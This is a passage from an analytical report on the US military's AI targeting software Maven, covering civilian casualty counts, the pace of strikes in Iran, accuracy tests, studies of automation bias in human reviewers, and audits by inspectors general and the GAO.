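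The article concludes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. It also says that establishing AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions is "nigh impossible" because so little has been disclosed. Both statements are fair, but the headlines in The Intercept and on Airwars' site mention the arrival of AI alongside the rise in deaths, and many readers will infer that AI caused the rise. The counts would look the same if Maven had prevented some deaths while looser rules caused many more.

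Researchers could learn something from the existing data by splitting the earlier period at the date when the rules changed. To isolate Maven's effect, they would need to know which of the 153 strikes had used it, which CENTCOM said it could not tell them in al-Rawi's case. Repeating the study for recent years would be even harder. AFRICOM stopped publishing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, though it had announced at least 104 strikes in 2026 by the end of November, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026).

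### The pace of the bombing in Iran

Airwars has also compared how quickly different air forces struck targets. *Record pace of strikes in Iran bombing campaign* (2026), published a week into the war, takes the figures below from official announcements. The daily average for the campaign against Islamic State is calculated from that campaign's total.

| Campaign | Targets announced | Average per day |
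|---|---|---|
| US and Israel in Iran, first 100 hours, 2026 | About 4,000 | About 1,000 |
| Israel in Lebanon, first 24 hours, September 2024 | 1,600 | Fell to 280 later that week |
| Israel in Gaza, first 23 days, 2023 | 11,000 | 478 |
| Israel in Iran, 12 days, June 2025 | 900 | 75 |
| US in Yemen, 52 days, 2025 | More than 1,000 | About 20 |
| US-led coalition against Islamic State, first six months | Just over 3,000 | About 17 |

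The United States and Israel struck about 17,000 targets in Iran during the 40-day war. The United States reported more than 13,000, and The Jerusalem Post gives an Israeli figure of around 4,000. The average of about 425 a day is slightly below Israel's rate in the first weeks in Gaza, so only the opening days of the Iran war set a record for targets struck per day.

What counts as a "target" also varies. Israel's 4,000 targets had about 6,700 components, because one target could be an entire base with several buildings. Airwars estimated Israel's share of the targets hit in the first four days at 2,000, assuming it kept up its first-day rate of 500. If the final count of 4,000 is right, Israel either hit half of all its targets in those four days or counted them differently at the start.

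Airwars thinks the rate makes it likely that AI was helping to fill the US target lists. *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives a more ordinary explanation for the changes in pace. US forces began with CENTCOM's long-standing target list, then slowed down, probably to save missiles that cost around $3.5 million each. They sped up after a week because weakened air defences let aircraft drop cheaper bombs. In the last two weeks US forces were still hitting an average of 273 targets a day, according to The Independent's *US-Iran war in numbers* (2026). Software may have been finding new targets after the prepared list ran out, or the list may have been very long.

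A faster campaign does not necessarily kill more civilians per target. A brief by CIVIC, the Center for Civilians in Conflict, with Airwars and Human Rights Activists in Iran (HRA), reports that HRA recorded at least 1,443 civilian deaths from US and Israeli air strikes up to 23 March. Based on official totals, the two air forces had hit an estimated 12,000 targets by then, or about 12 deaths per 100 targets. For the slower campaign in Yemen, Airwars' later minimum of 224 deaths works out at about 22 per 100.

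The lower rate can't be attributed to AI, because the targets in Iran included ships and missile stores, which may have had few civilians nearby, and HRA expected its count to rise. The Loop's *Why civilian harm is difficult to measure in short urban air campaigns* adds that monitors may struggle during short, intense operations. Even at the lower rate, the strikes in Iran had killed more than six times as many civilians in under four weeks as those in Yemen did in seven weeks.

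### The claim that AI can spare civilians

People who expect AI to reduce civilian harm mostly argue that it can show planners what they would otherwise miss. For this purpose, Palantir built a search for schools and hospitals near a target and a tool for detecting people there. Lauren Spink of CIVIC, which campaigns for fewer civilian casualties, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that AI could help armed forces "improve their track record". She suggested using it to predict more accurately how a weapon would damage civilian infrastructure, based on terrain and local building materials. A blast might bring down mud-brick walls, for example, but not concrete ones. Just Security also accepts that AI may offer ways to reduce harm, though its article is mainly about the risks.

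In the research on Afghanistan that Rebecca Crootof cites, half the cases of civilian harm began with someone misidentifying a target. A program that caught even some of those errors would save lives.

Measured results are harder to find. Neither Spink nor Palantir's engineers gave the magazine a figure for harm avoided. The US Air Force said its June 2025 test in Nevada was meant to reduce mental workload and speed up parts of the targeting process, which are different goals from avoiding harm. When Airwars and The Intercept asked Palantir about their findings, a spokesperson called the company's "superior technology" critical to protecting civilians in war, but the quoted reply contains no evidence for this.

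An increase in strikes could also outweigh a real reduction in deaths per strike. If software cut deaths per strike by a quarter and the air force then carried out twice as many strikes, total deaths would rise by half. Steven Feldstein, the former State Department official, told O'Connor that armed forces currently use these systems mainly for "generating as many potential high-value military targets for strikes as possible". Spink sees a tension between the speed AI offers and the time it takes to make sure no civilians are in the way.

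Pilots sometimes already know enough to decide whether to strike. Houston Cantwell, a retired brigadier general, told the magazine that he was flying over an Afghan town one night in 2010 when fighters in its buildings opened fire on an American convoy. The rules allowed him to bomb them, but he and his wingman held back because the bombs would also have destroyed the neighbouring buildings. Fifteen minutes later, a gunship with more suitable weapons dealt with the attackers. Software might have shown him how many people were in those neighbouring buildings, but he would still have had to decide whether the convoy could wait.

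## Tests of accuracy and experiments on human review

Researchers outside the military cannot measure how often Maven was wrong, because the military rarely says which strikes used it. Controlled tests avoid this problem because the testers know the right answers in advance. Few test results for targeting software are public, and the best known are several years old. Researchers have published more about how well people catch a machine's mistakes, though mostly from experiments with volunteers and simple pictures.

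### The 60 per cent figure

The usually cited figures for Maven's accuracy come from a February 2024 Bloomberg report. According to *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, a summary of that report, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time in tests, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts working with the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Just Security reports that the objects were tanks and that Maven's rate fell to 30 per cent in snow.

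The Corps began testing the software in 2020. OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024) describes an evening that summer when a program searched satellite pictures, identified a decommissioned tank and prompted soldiers to confirm it before alerting a rocket launcher. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that in another early exercise, the software had to find an inflatable tank in the open.

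*Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book on Maven, says the models struggled with images from the war in Ukraine, which showed snow and Russian tanks that had lost their turrets. Training a single model could take 10,000 accurately labelled images, and only about two dozen of more than 1,500 models were used in Ukraine.

The public summaries do not explain what the 60 per cent measures. It may be the share of real tanks that Maven found, which would leave out false alarms. Suppose an area holds 50 tanks and 5,000 lorries, and a model finds 30 of the tanks but also marks one lorry in every hundred as a tank. It has found 60 per cent of the tanks, but 50 of its 80 marks are on lorries. These false alarms would endanger the lorry drivers, and no published figure covers them. The summaries also leave out how long the analysts had. A person who needs ten minutes to reach 84 per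 cent and a program that reaches 60 per cent in a second would suit different jobs.

Accounts also conflict on where Maven performed badly. The summary of the Bloomberg report says Maven's training data came mostly from deserts and that it did worse elsewhere. Airwars says Maven's accuracy could fall below 30 per cent in deserts like western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly. Both could be true if the training images showed deserts in clear weather, but confirming this would require the original test results.

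These figures are now out of date. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a study of how the Corps helped to develop the Maven Smart System, describes a 90-day cycle of building, testing and correcting the software. When soldiers noticed that a model did worse as the weather changed, they worked with the developers to improve it. The models in use in 2026 have probably gone through many such corrections.

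It is hard to say how much Maven's performance has improved. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, one of the most detailed public guides to the platform, says it has improved dramatically "by all accounts" but gives no accuracy figure. Just Security was still quoting the early results in mid-2026. The Pentagon may have released newer results, but neither article cites any.

### Right about the picture, wrong about the target

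Even a model that found every tank and never labelled a lorry as one could contribute to a strike on the wrong place. Image tests measure whether a label fits a picture, but a target folder also has to be right about whether the picture is recent, what people use the building for and who is nearby.

Accuracy tests can miss errors caused by outdated images. The school in Minab had once been part of the naval base next door, so a model shown a picture from 2012 could correctly label it "building inside a military compound". An accuracy test would count that label as a success, although a strike based on it in 2026 would have hit a school. To test for stale data, examiners would have to give the system old pictures of places that have since changed and count how often it warned the user that the pictures might be out of date.

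Another gap concerns the red cross, red crescent and red crystal, the emblems that mark medical staff, hospitals and other people and places protected by the law of armed conflict. Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* reports that the Pentagon does not specifically require checks that targeting algorithms recognise aid workers, and has no clear standard for judging whether they do. It adds that the emblems "appear to be absent" from the training data or that models treat them as background. The caution is warranted because most of the training data is secret.

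Aid groups can also look like armed ones. They travel in convoys, sometimes in armoured vehicles, store goods in guarded compounds and use a lot of radio equipment. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an aid worker and nine other civilians. He had loaded water jugs into his car, and the military mistook them for explosives. Just Security raises the possibility that software trained to spot car bombs flagged him, but accepts that outsiders cannot know whether it did. A human observer could have made the same mistake. Testers could show such a system videos of people loading water, cooking gas and explosives, and see whether it can tell the three apart.

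The article proposes that the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation add a pass/fail test, which a system would fail if it recommended a strike where a protected emblem was present. The test would be fairly easy to run, and a system that failed it would clearly need work. Passing would prove less, because a red cross painted on a roof may not show up in infrared, many aid groups use their own logos, and the Minab school had murals but no reported emblem. An enemy could also paint a red cross on a missile store, although, according to Just Security, this would not release an attacker from the duty to protect civilians.

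### Wrong advice about aircraft

If the software makes mistakes, the reviewer has to catch them. Experimenters can measure how often people catch mistakes by deliberately giving them some wrong advice.

The largest study of this kind in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile from the shape of the wings and tail. Participants had seven or ten seconds for each picture. They then received a recommendation, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer.

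People who knew least about AI switched their answers after about 20 per cent of its recommendations. The rate was 25 per cent among people with a moderate background in AI and 16 per cent among those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, while more knowledge makes them careful. But they counted all switches, including those from a wrong answer to a right one. Participants also averaged only 2.65 correct answers in five practice rounds, barely better than chance, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice.

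A later study suggests that military staff may do this task differently from the public, which Horowitz and Kahn had seen no reason to expect. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the civilians 9.0 per cent. In rounds where the advice was wrong, cadets followed it an estimated 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent, after adjusting for practice scores, age and other differences.

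The study could not establish whether military training explains the gap. The cadets answered in 2025 and the civilians in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. The cadets were also better at the task to begin with, getting 77 per cent correct when practising against the civilians' 52 per cent, and statistical adjustment may not fully remove the effect of this difference.

Cadets switched almost twice as often when they heard that the adviser had gone through "extensive testing and training" as when they heard that testing was still under way. This is sensible if the description is true, but a confident briefing could also make trained officers less sceptical of a system that has not been tested well.

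Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that people ignored good advice much more often than they followed bad advice. The 45 per cent figure is probably too high, because the study seems to have counted participants as rejecting the advice when they already agreed with it and had no reason to switch. The number of rounds in the analysis is about what it would be if every easier round with AI advice were included, even those where the advice matched the participant's first answer.

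Rejecting a system's correct advice can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the *USS Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner. In their account, the ship's combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overruled it. Rebecca Crootof gives the reverse account. Anyone citing the case as a lesson about trust in machines should first establish what the system displayed.

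The cadet experiment could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the software gave no warning. These errors may be more relevant to Minab, where some staff reportedly expected Maven to flag old intelligence and it did not. A cadet who is good at rejecting wrong answers from the software might still overlook a problem it failed to flag.

### A robot that answered at random

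People did much worse in a simulation of drone strikes described in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight pictures, each for about two-thirds of a second, with symbols marking enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or a civilian. A robot gave its opinion, they answered again, and then they decided whether to fire a missile. The robot had told them that it could be wrong, but they did not know that its answers were random.

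When the robot disagreed with them, 135 participants in a laboratory reversed their answers 58.3 per cent of the time, and 423 people online did so 67.3 per cent of the time. In the laboratory, accuracy fell from 72.1 per cent before the robot spoke to 53.8 per cent after it disagreed. Online, it fell from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

Holbrook and colleagues say they did not intend the task to represent real military procedure. Real air strikes are not approved this way, and the participants were not trained analysts. The comparison with the cadets is still useful. In the easier aircraft rounds, the cadets could look at the wing again and check it against the guide, while participants in the drone simulation had only their memory and the robot's opinion. The two experiments differed in other ways too, but the results are consistent with the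 idea that people resist bad advice better when they can examine the evidence themselves. An analyst who sees only a score and cannot open the original picture is in a position closer to that of Holbrook's volunteers than to that of the cadets.

### Mistakes in longer answers

Analysts now also review summaries and reports written by language models, and these are harder to check than the outline of an aircraft's wing. Researchers have tested how well people review such text mainly with civilian tasks.

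*Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) compared people who labelled material with several kinds of AI help to people who worked alone. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its verdict together with its evidence and reasoning did significantly worse than those without help. Their odds of choosing the right label were a little under half as high, so someone who would get 80 per cent right alone would get about 65 per cent right with this help. People who saw only the verdict did not do significantly worse. An explanation may therefore make a wrong target recommendation more convincing, unless it leads the analyst to the original source.

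For *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026), researchers planted errors in a model's answers, some of them imitating outdated information. The people who relied on the model least tended to read the task carefully first, verify the answer and then work more independently, while those who relied on it most kept returning to its answers. An intelligence analyst could similarly read the original reports before opening an AI summary, though this would use up some of the time the summary was meant to save.

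On-screen prompts do not reliably make people think critically about AI output. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people judged AI-written plans and drafts less accurately when these contained planted errors. Participants asked to examine the AI's assumptions did slightly worse than those who saw no prompt, while those asked "what if" questions did best.

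Warnings may do more to make reviewers careful. Vicente and Matute's *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports three experiments with medical decisions in which stressing an AI's risk of error reduced its influence. By that logic, a label reading "wrong in one case out of ten" would make a reviewer more careful than one reading "90 per cent accurate", though the two mean the same. The Pentagon would need an up-to-date error rate to use either label.

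### Twenty people and a thousand targets

Reviewers also need time. Officials and analysts often illustrate Maven's efficiency by comparing a staff of 20 with one of 2,000. The comparison comes from the 18th Airborne Corps' Scarlet Dragon exercises, in which staff find possible targets, filter out those they may not lawfully attack and eventually fire live rounds at practice targets. Probasco, who interviewed people involved and watched one exercise, writes that a cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as the cell of more than 2,000 that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Airwars attributes the comparison to Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

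"Performance" here seems to mean efficiency, which the general in charge used to judge progress. Probasco does not say how many wrong targets either cell approved, and an exercise with practice targets would not show how many civilians a mistake might kill. Kahn and colleagues cite her when they write that Maven cut targeting time by a factor of 100, but she reports a hundredfold reduction in staff.

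The claim of 1,000 decisions an hour has also become stronger as it has been repeated. Probasco wrote in 2024 that Army leaders "hope" to achieve this rate, and Army Times wrote that the system "may allow" it. Airwars reports that Whitworth said in 2025 that Maven could already do it. The software may have improved in between, but neither Airwars nor Probasco cites a measurement.

A team of 20 would have 28,800 minutes of work a day if all 20 posts were filled day and night (20 × 24 × 60). At 1,000 targets a day, that leaves 28.8 minutes for each target. If the same 20 people split the day into two shifts, only ten are on duty at a time, which leaves 14.4 minutes. The slowest pace in the table is the average over the 38 days of the Iran campaign. The figure of 5,000 a day is the capacity Manson gives for Maven with language models, according to GZERO Media (2026).

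| Pace | Minutes per target, 20 on duty | Minutes per target, 10 on duty |
|---|---|---|
| 342 a day | 84 | 42 |
| 1,000 a day | 28.8 | 14.4 |
| 5,000 a day | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 1,000 an hour | 1.2 | 0.6 |

These are not estimates of how long anyone spent on a target in Iran, because far more than 20 people worked on that campaign and planners had prepared many of the targets long before. The team would also have to do all its work in those minutes, including choosing weapons and answering the phone.

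The number of decisions per hour also means little without the number of approvals, because reviewers can sensibly dismiss weak suggestions quickly and spend longer on the rest. At 1,000 decisions an hour, 20 people have 1,200 minutes between them. If they dismiss 900 weak suggestions in ten seconds each, they use 150 minutes and have 10.5 minutes for each of the other 100. If they approve most of the suggestions, they have little more than a minute for each. That would still be longer than the 20 seconds one Israeli officer said he spent on each name from Lavender, although Kahn and colleagues consider early reports of such quick reviews "likely incorrect".

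### How many bad files would get through

A small error rate can still leave many bad files in a large campaign. If 1 per cent of 13,000 target files were stale, meaning that the site was no longer what the file said, and reviewers caught 90 per cent of those, 13 of the 130 stale files would remain. Both percentages are invented because the real ones are not public. The table shows how many stale files would remain under other assumptions.

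| Share of files that are stale | Review catches 50% | Review catches 90% | Review catches 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (13 files) | 6.5 | 1.3 | 0.1 |
| 1% (130 files) | 65 | 13 | 1.3 |
| 5% (650 files) | 325 | 65 | 6.5 |

One of the 13 remaining files could point to a school, though not every file would lead to civilian deaths. A missile store might have become an empty shed, or aircrew might notice the change and turn back.

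The machine's error rate may affect the share of errors that reviewers catch. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of automation research, which found that people made more errors of trust with a consistently accurate machine than with one whose accuracy varied. People who rarely see mistakes may stop looking for them. Suppose better data halved the share of stale files to 0.5 per cent, but reviewers relaxed and caught only 80 per cent of them. Of the 65 stale files, 13 would still get through, as many as before.

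A second reviewer would help only if she did not tend to miss the same errors as the first. If each caught 90 per cent of the errors independently, about one of the 130 stale files would get past both. But if both relied on the same outdated database entries, the second could approve all 13 files that the first had missed.

### Could software improve the checks?

Supporters of Maven can reply that this arithmetic treats every minute as equally useful. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran Project Maven, said in an interview quoted by CSIS that before such tools, staff spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. His figures are a rough impression, but the point is reasonable. By his estimate, an analyst who had half an hour for a target would have spent less than a minute on analysis. If software cut the gathering to ten minutes, she could spend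 twenty analysing the evidence.

Software can also check images that nobody would otherwise see. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to go through one day of its images. A program that checks every no-strike site for new walls or playgrounds would miss some changes, but people working without it would never get to most of the sites. Software can also flag old images, and Palantir reportedly added checks of this kind to Maven after the Minab strike.

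Some evidence from medicine suggests that AI can help people who must decide quickly. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) reports that 35 medical providers in simulated emergencies made correct decisions more often with AI information and recommendations than with no AI support, though there was a trade-off between accuracy and time. The study was small, and its results may not apply to targeting, because a doctor usually has the patient present, while a targeting analyst may have only a picture from last year.

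Commanders can use the time that software saves to give reviewers more time or to attack more targets. Manson told GZERO Media that targeting now moves so fast that the ability to cross-check is quietly eroding. CSIS, by contrast, says Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor". Neither gives a figure for how many errors reviewers catch.

The Pentagon could settle much of this with an experiment. Testers would take old target folders for which they know the truth and plant errors in some of them, such as a picture from before a school opened, two merged records that describe different places, or a summary that leaves out a clinic. They would then randomly assign trained targeting teams to work with the old tools, with Maven, or with Maven and its new warnings. Each team would work at several speeds, such as thirty minutes, five minutes and 72 seconds per folder. The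 testers would count how many planted errors each team caught and how many good targets it wrongly rejected, since a team that rejected everything would catch every error. Some planted errors should be ones the software is known to miss, to show whether people check less carefully when it gives no warning.

By the usual statistical standards, distinguishing a catch rate of 90 per cent from one of 80 per cent would require about 200 planted errors in each group. If only one folder in a hundred contained an error, as in the example above, each group would have to review 20,000 folders. Testers would probably plant errors in one folder in ten instead, which would make reviewers more alert than they would be in a real campaign. To correct for that, testers could add a few test folders to routine exercises over a year without telling staff which ones.

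## What auditors and test offices have examined

Auditors can answer some of these questions from records, without running an experiment. An inspector general can demand target files, contracts and internal messages that journalists rarely see. Two inspectors general spent 17 months evaluating part of Maven, but their report is classified. Other official auditors have published more about the Pentagon's rules for AI, its staff for preventing civilian harm and the office that tests its weapons.

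### The classified evaluation of Maven

The Pentagon's inspector general announced the evaluation in September 2024, together with the inspector general of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which runs Maven's image recognition. According to DefenseScoop's *Watchdogs move to evaluate NGA’s Maven integration*, the Pentagon's office chose the subject itself. It had already reported on Maven's early development in 2019 and on its contracting in 2022. The new evaluation aimed to assess how effectively the NGA had integrated Maven into its own work and supplied it to the rest of the military.

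The two offices issued their *Joint Evaluation of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Integration of Maven* on 10 February 2026, eighteen days before the war with Iran began. The Department of Defense Office of Inspector General (OIG), which also calls itself the Department of War OIG, says on its website that no redacted version is available. The official listing for the report shows one open recommendation, with the words "Report is Classified" in place of the recommendation's text.

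The NGA's inspector general, however, published a short summary in its *Semiannual Report to Congress* (2026). The inspectors found that the agency had made "significant progress" and had followed Pentagon policy in supplying Maven to others, but had no formal process for deciding which AI capabilities to develop or maintain first. They recommended that it write one, with milestones, a plan for upkeep and a set way for military commands to submit requests and have them ranked. This is presumably the recommendation missing from the Pentagon's listing, since each office gives only one.

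The lack of a formal process for handling requests could affect targeting. If one command asked for a model that spots playgrounds, another asked for a better launcher detector, and the agency built only the detector, a formal process would leave a record of who asked for the playground model and why the agency didn't build it. Larry Lewis has complained that militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, and a register of requests would also show whether this is true of Maven.

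The favourable finding concerns integration, not accuracy. An agency can install a program in every office and train everyone to use it, and the program can still mistake lorries for launchers. The summary includes no error rate and does not describe how analysts review detections. The classified text may cover both, although the announced objective did not require it to.

The evaluation also concentrated on the NGA's share of Maven, while the Pentagon's digital and AI office, the CDAO, runs the Maven Smart System. In September, Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (2026) reported that all US combatant commands used the platform and that the Pentagon was finding new uses for it in logistics and budgeting. A good result for the NGA's image models would not show how well the Maven Smart System handles an outdated database entry like the one for Minab.

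In March 2026 the NGA's inspector general began two reviews that may come closer to the subject, one of the agency's support to the "Targeting Enterprise" and the other of its support to combatant commands. Their objectives are classified, and the office expected to finish both in May. The reviews began within weeks of the Minab strike, but the timing alone does not show that the strike prompted them. The office was also evaluating how the NGA checks the quality of the basic mapping data it acquires, after concerns from earlier reviews and senior leaders. A search for schools around a target depends on this kind of data.

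### Rules that were due in 2022

On 29 June 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general opened a follow-up into what officials had done about earlier recommendations on AI. The memorandum announcing it, Department of War OIG's *Follow-up Evaluation on Artificial Intelligence Recommendations* (2026), lists five reports, including the Maven evaluation, a classified 2023 report on language technology in the intelligence agencies and two reports on quantum technologies. The follow-up should establish whether the NGA has written down its process for ranking requests, but its stated objective does not include testing Maven.

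For its *Evaluation of the Effectiveness of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office’s …* (2024), the Department of Defense OIG had planned to examine how the CDAO buys and develops AI, which would have brought the auditors closer to targeting software. They found so much unfinished policy that they examined only that.

The CDAO was supposed to have a charter by 1 June 2022, but two years later the charter and the instruction for implementing it were still drafts. More than 60 official documents still gave responsibilities to four offices that had merged to form the CDAO, and the drafts dealt with only six of those documents. If one of the documents assigned test approval to a defunct office, for example, a team building a targeting tool might not know whom to ask. The CDAO and the Pentagon's chief information officer also disagreed about what "digital infrastructure" meant, and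 so about who was in charge of it. The CDAO had a Responsible AI Toolkit for checking projects against the Pentagon's ethical principles, but it described the process as voluntary.

The CDAO soon produced a plan for carrying out its AI strategy, which satisfied one recommendation. The recommendation to issue the charter and the instruction was apparently still open in June 2026, four years after the original deadline, since it appears in a follow-up that covers only open recommendations. The office may since have been renamed. In the autumn, Soldier Systems Daily (2026) carried a notice from a Pentagon "Super Intelligence Office" that supports the Maven Smart System and appears to be the CDAO's successor. If so, the office name used in the 60 documents has now been replaced twice.

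According to a Government Accountability Office (GAO) finding reported by The Washington Times (2026), the Pentagon's research and engineering office estimates that it knows about only 70 to 80 per cent of what the armed services are developing in fields that include AI. A service could therefore build a targeting tool without that office knowing. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) covers purchasing across the federal government and contains little relevant to targeting beyond its finding that some officials had trouble finding technical experts to evaluate contractors' proposals.

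### How sure is sure enough?

Some audits that do not mention AI deal more directly with the decision to strike. In a May 2026 report on civilian harm, the Department of War OIG (2026) describes its 2021 examination of CENTCOM's targeting. It found that CENTCOM and its subordinate commands had followed doctrine and their own procedures before and during strikes. But they had kept inconsistent records of civilian casualty reports, so CENTCOM could not show that its forces had followed policy on those reports or draw proper lessons from them.

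In February 2026 the Department of Defense inspector general completed *The DoD Should Standardize Terminology for Targeting*, a classified advisory that makes two recommendations. The civilian harm report describes part of the problem. The Joint Staff, which supports the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, had not set common levels of confidence that intelligence must reach before a commander may treat a target as positively identified. It had added standard wording to its doctrine, but commanders do not have to follow doctrine. The Joint Staff replied that its instructions had called only for standard wording.

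Common standards for how sure an officer has to be would matter more as software supplies more of the evidence. If a model marks a vehicle as a launcher with a score of 0.8, one command might accept that as positive identification while another might also require an intercepted call, even if the score is accurate.

The inspector general has also begun checking whether forces in Latin America and the Caribbean followed the six phases of the targeting cycle. The memorandum that opened the Department of War OIG's *Evaluation of U.S. Southern Command Joint Targeting Cycle* (2026) does not mention AI, but auditors who trace a strike through all six phases will probably read the target folder and the validation record. They would see what any software contributed if staff had recorded it.

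### The civilian harm programme

The Pentagon's civilian harm staff were meant to catch mistakes before a strike. ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, traces their work to a review ordered by James Mattis, Trump's first defence secretary, after US operations killed large numbers of civilians in Iraq and Syria in 2017. The issue then received little attention until the Kabul drone strike of August 2021. That strike and a New York Times series on civilian deaths led to the 2022 action plan, which set out 11 objectives and 133 actions to be completed by September 2025. About 200 people worked on the programme, roughly 30 of them at the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence.

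Two laws support the programme. The defence authorization act for 2019 requires a senior civilian official to develop a policy on civilian casualties and oversee compliance with it. The act for 2023 requires the Secretary of Defense to operate the Center.

Several of the 133 actions addressed weaknesses that AI can make worse. The plan called for red teams, people outside the targeting staff who challenge its assumptions to prevent misidentified targets. It also called for training in cognitive bias, which could help an analyst question an AI-generated label as well as a colleague's hunch. The Army reopened a school for red teams in 2023, but the Joint Staff later told the inspector general that the Army had dropped the training for lack of money.

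In February 2025 the acting head of Pentagon policy and the Secretary of the Army each proposed shrinking or eliminating the Center. That May the Pentagon asked Congress to repeal the law that requires it. Hegseth had not announced a decision by April 2026, but most of the staff had already gone. Former staff told ProPublica that about 90 per cent of the programme had disappeared and that most commands had no more than one adviser. CENTCOM, whose team of ten had shrunk to one, refilled "a handful" of posts to help with the Iran campaign.

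Wes Bryant, who led harm assessments at the Center, told The Intercept (2026) that officials kept part of the programme mostly so they could say they were following the law. He lost his job in the cuts and now campaigns against them, but the inspector general also found that the Center had lost many of its staff and leaders. According to a headline in The Intercept (2026), the Pentagon "Brought in AI Assessments" after cutting the staff. If the new software relies on the same databases as the targeting software, it may repeat the same mistakes.

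Opponents of the programme argue that the law of war and ordinary targeting procedure already protect civilians, and that more oversight could make commanders hesitate. Minab is a difficult case for that argument, because the ordinary procedure was in place and the school stayed on the target list. But Minab does not prove that a full team would have found the school. In March, some officials told ProPublica that the programme would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the previous year. The safer conclusion is the one other current and former staff had given the outlet by July, that it was impossible to know whether a stronger team would have prevented deaths in Yemen and Iran.

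### What the inspector general could not see

The inspector general's report of 13 May 2026 compares the programme before and after the cuts. In February 2025 the auditors judged all 11 objectives mostly or partly complete. By July they considered all 11 at risk, and the Pentagon had fully met none of them by the September deadline.

The cuts were one of several reasons. Fifteen parts of the Pentagon had trouble hiring qualified people, and the programme's steering committee did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024. In March 2024 the GAO had found that some officials did not know what would count as an improvement. The Pentagon rejected the GAO's advice to set performance measures, so it is hard to show how much harm the programme prevented before the cuts.

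The Army also stopped paying for a database of civilian harm reports that was due in October 2025. The Center needed it for three of the nine purposes the law sets. The Intercept (2026) notes that on the day the report came out, the top commander of the Iran war said the United States had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. Users who tested the unfinished database had found it unusable, but a finished version might have made it easier to match a family's report to a particular strike, which CENTCOM struggled to do after the death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi.

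Policy officials refused to let the auditors watch a steering committee meeting or open the tool that tracked the plan's progress. Policy staff said that reviewing the tool would not help because offices had entered their progress incorrectly. The Joint Staff said that it had verified the commands' progress itself and that the tool "was not used". The auditors could not resolve this contradiction without seeing the tool. Poor data is not one of the grounds on which a defence secretary may block an inquiry.

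Elbridge Colby, the under secretary for policy, replied that the Pentagon was obeying both laws because it had named the senior official and the Center still had full-time staff. He saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance. The inspector general answered that the official must also make sure that forces follow the policy, and left the recommendation unresolved. The Joint Staff also disputed several of the criticisms but endorsed the warning that losing the staff and money would increase the risk of civilian casualties and failed strikes, and asked the auditors to attribute that warning to the Joint Staff.

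The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon "may not comply" with its own policy, which the law requires it to have. Bryant called the report a "whitewash". The campaign group CIVIC goes further in Just Security, saying the report reveals violations of policy and federal law. CIVIC also mentions doubts about the office's independence, because the administration dismissed the previous inspector general and his successor had worked with the administration before. But the office began this evaluation before Trump returned to power, and CIVIC says many of the findings match its own research. Although the auditors wrote only "may", they did report the lost staff and the refusals.

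### Fewer testers and no public reports

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees trials of major systems, to cut its staff and drop any function the law did not require. The office lost about 74 per cent of its staff and nearly 80 per cent of its budget, according to Defense News.

Congress asked the GAO to examine the results of the cuts, and the GAO published its findings in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) reports that the GAO found the cuts limited "the depth and breadth of oversight". The remaining staff had to take on more programmes, some in fields they did not know, so an expert on armoured vehicles might now have to judge an image-recognition model.

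The office also does not oversee most fast-track programmes. Military Times (2026) reports that in February 2026 its oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on one of the Pentagon's quicker purchasing routes, although the office had received $10.6 million in fiscal 2024 to cover more of them. If a targeting tool is not on the list and is fielded on the 30-day timeline that Hegseth's January strategy set for new models, its users may be the first to find out how it fails.

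In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross objected that the office had removed all its public reports from its website. Reading them there now requires a Pentagon access card, even for reports that had been public for years. The law requires the office to publish its annual reports online. Warren and Norcross argued that publication helps ensure the Pentagon fixes serious faults before they hurt or kill service members, and asked for answers by 26 August.

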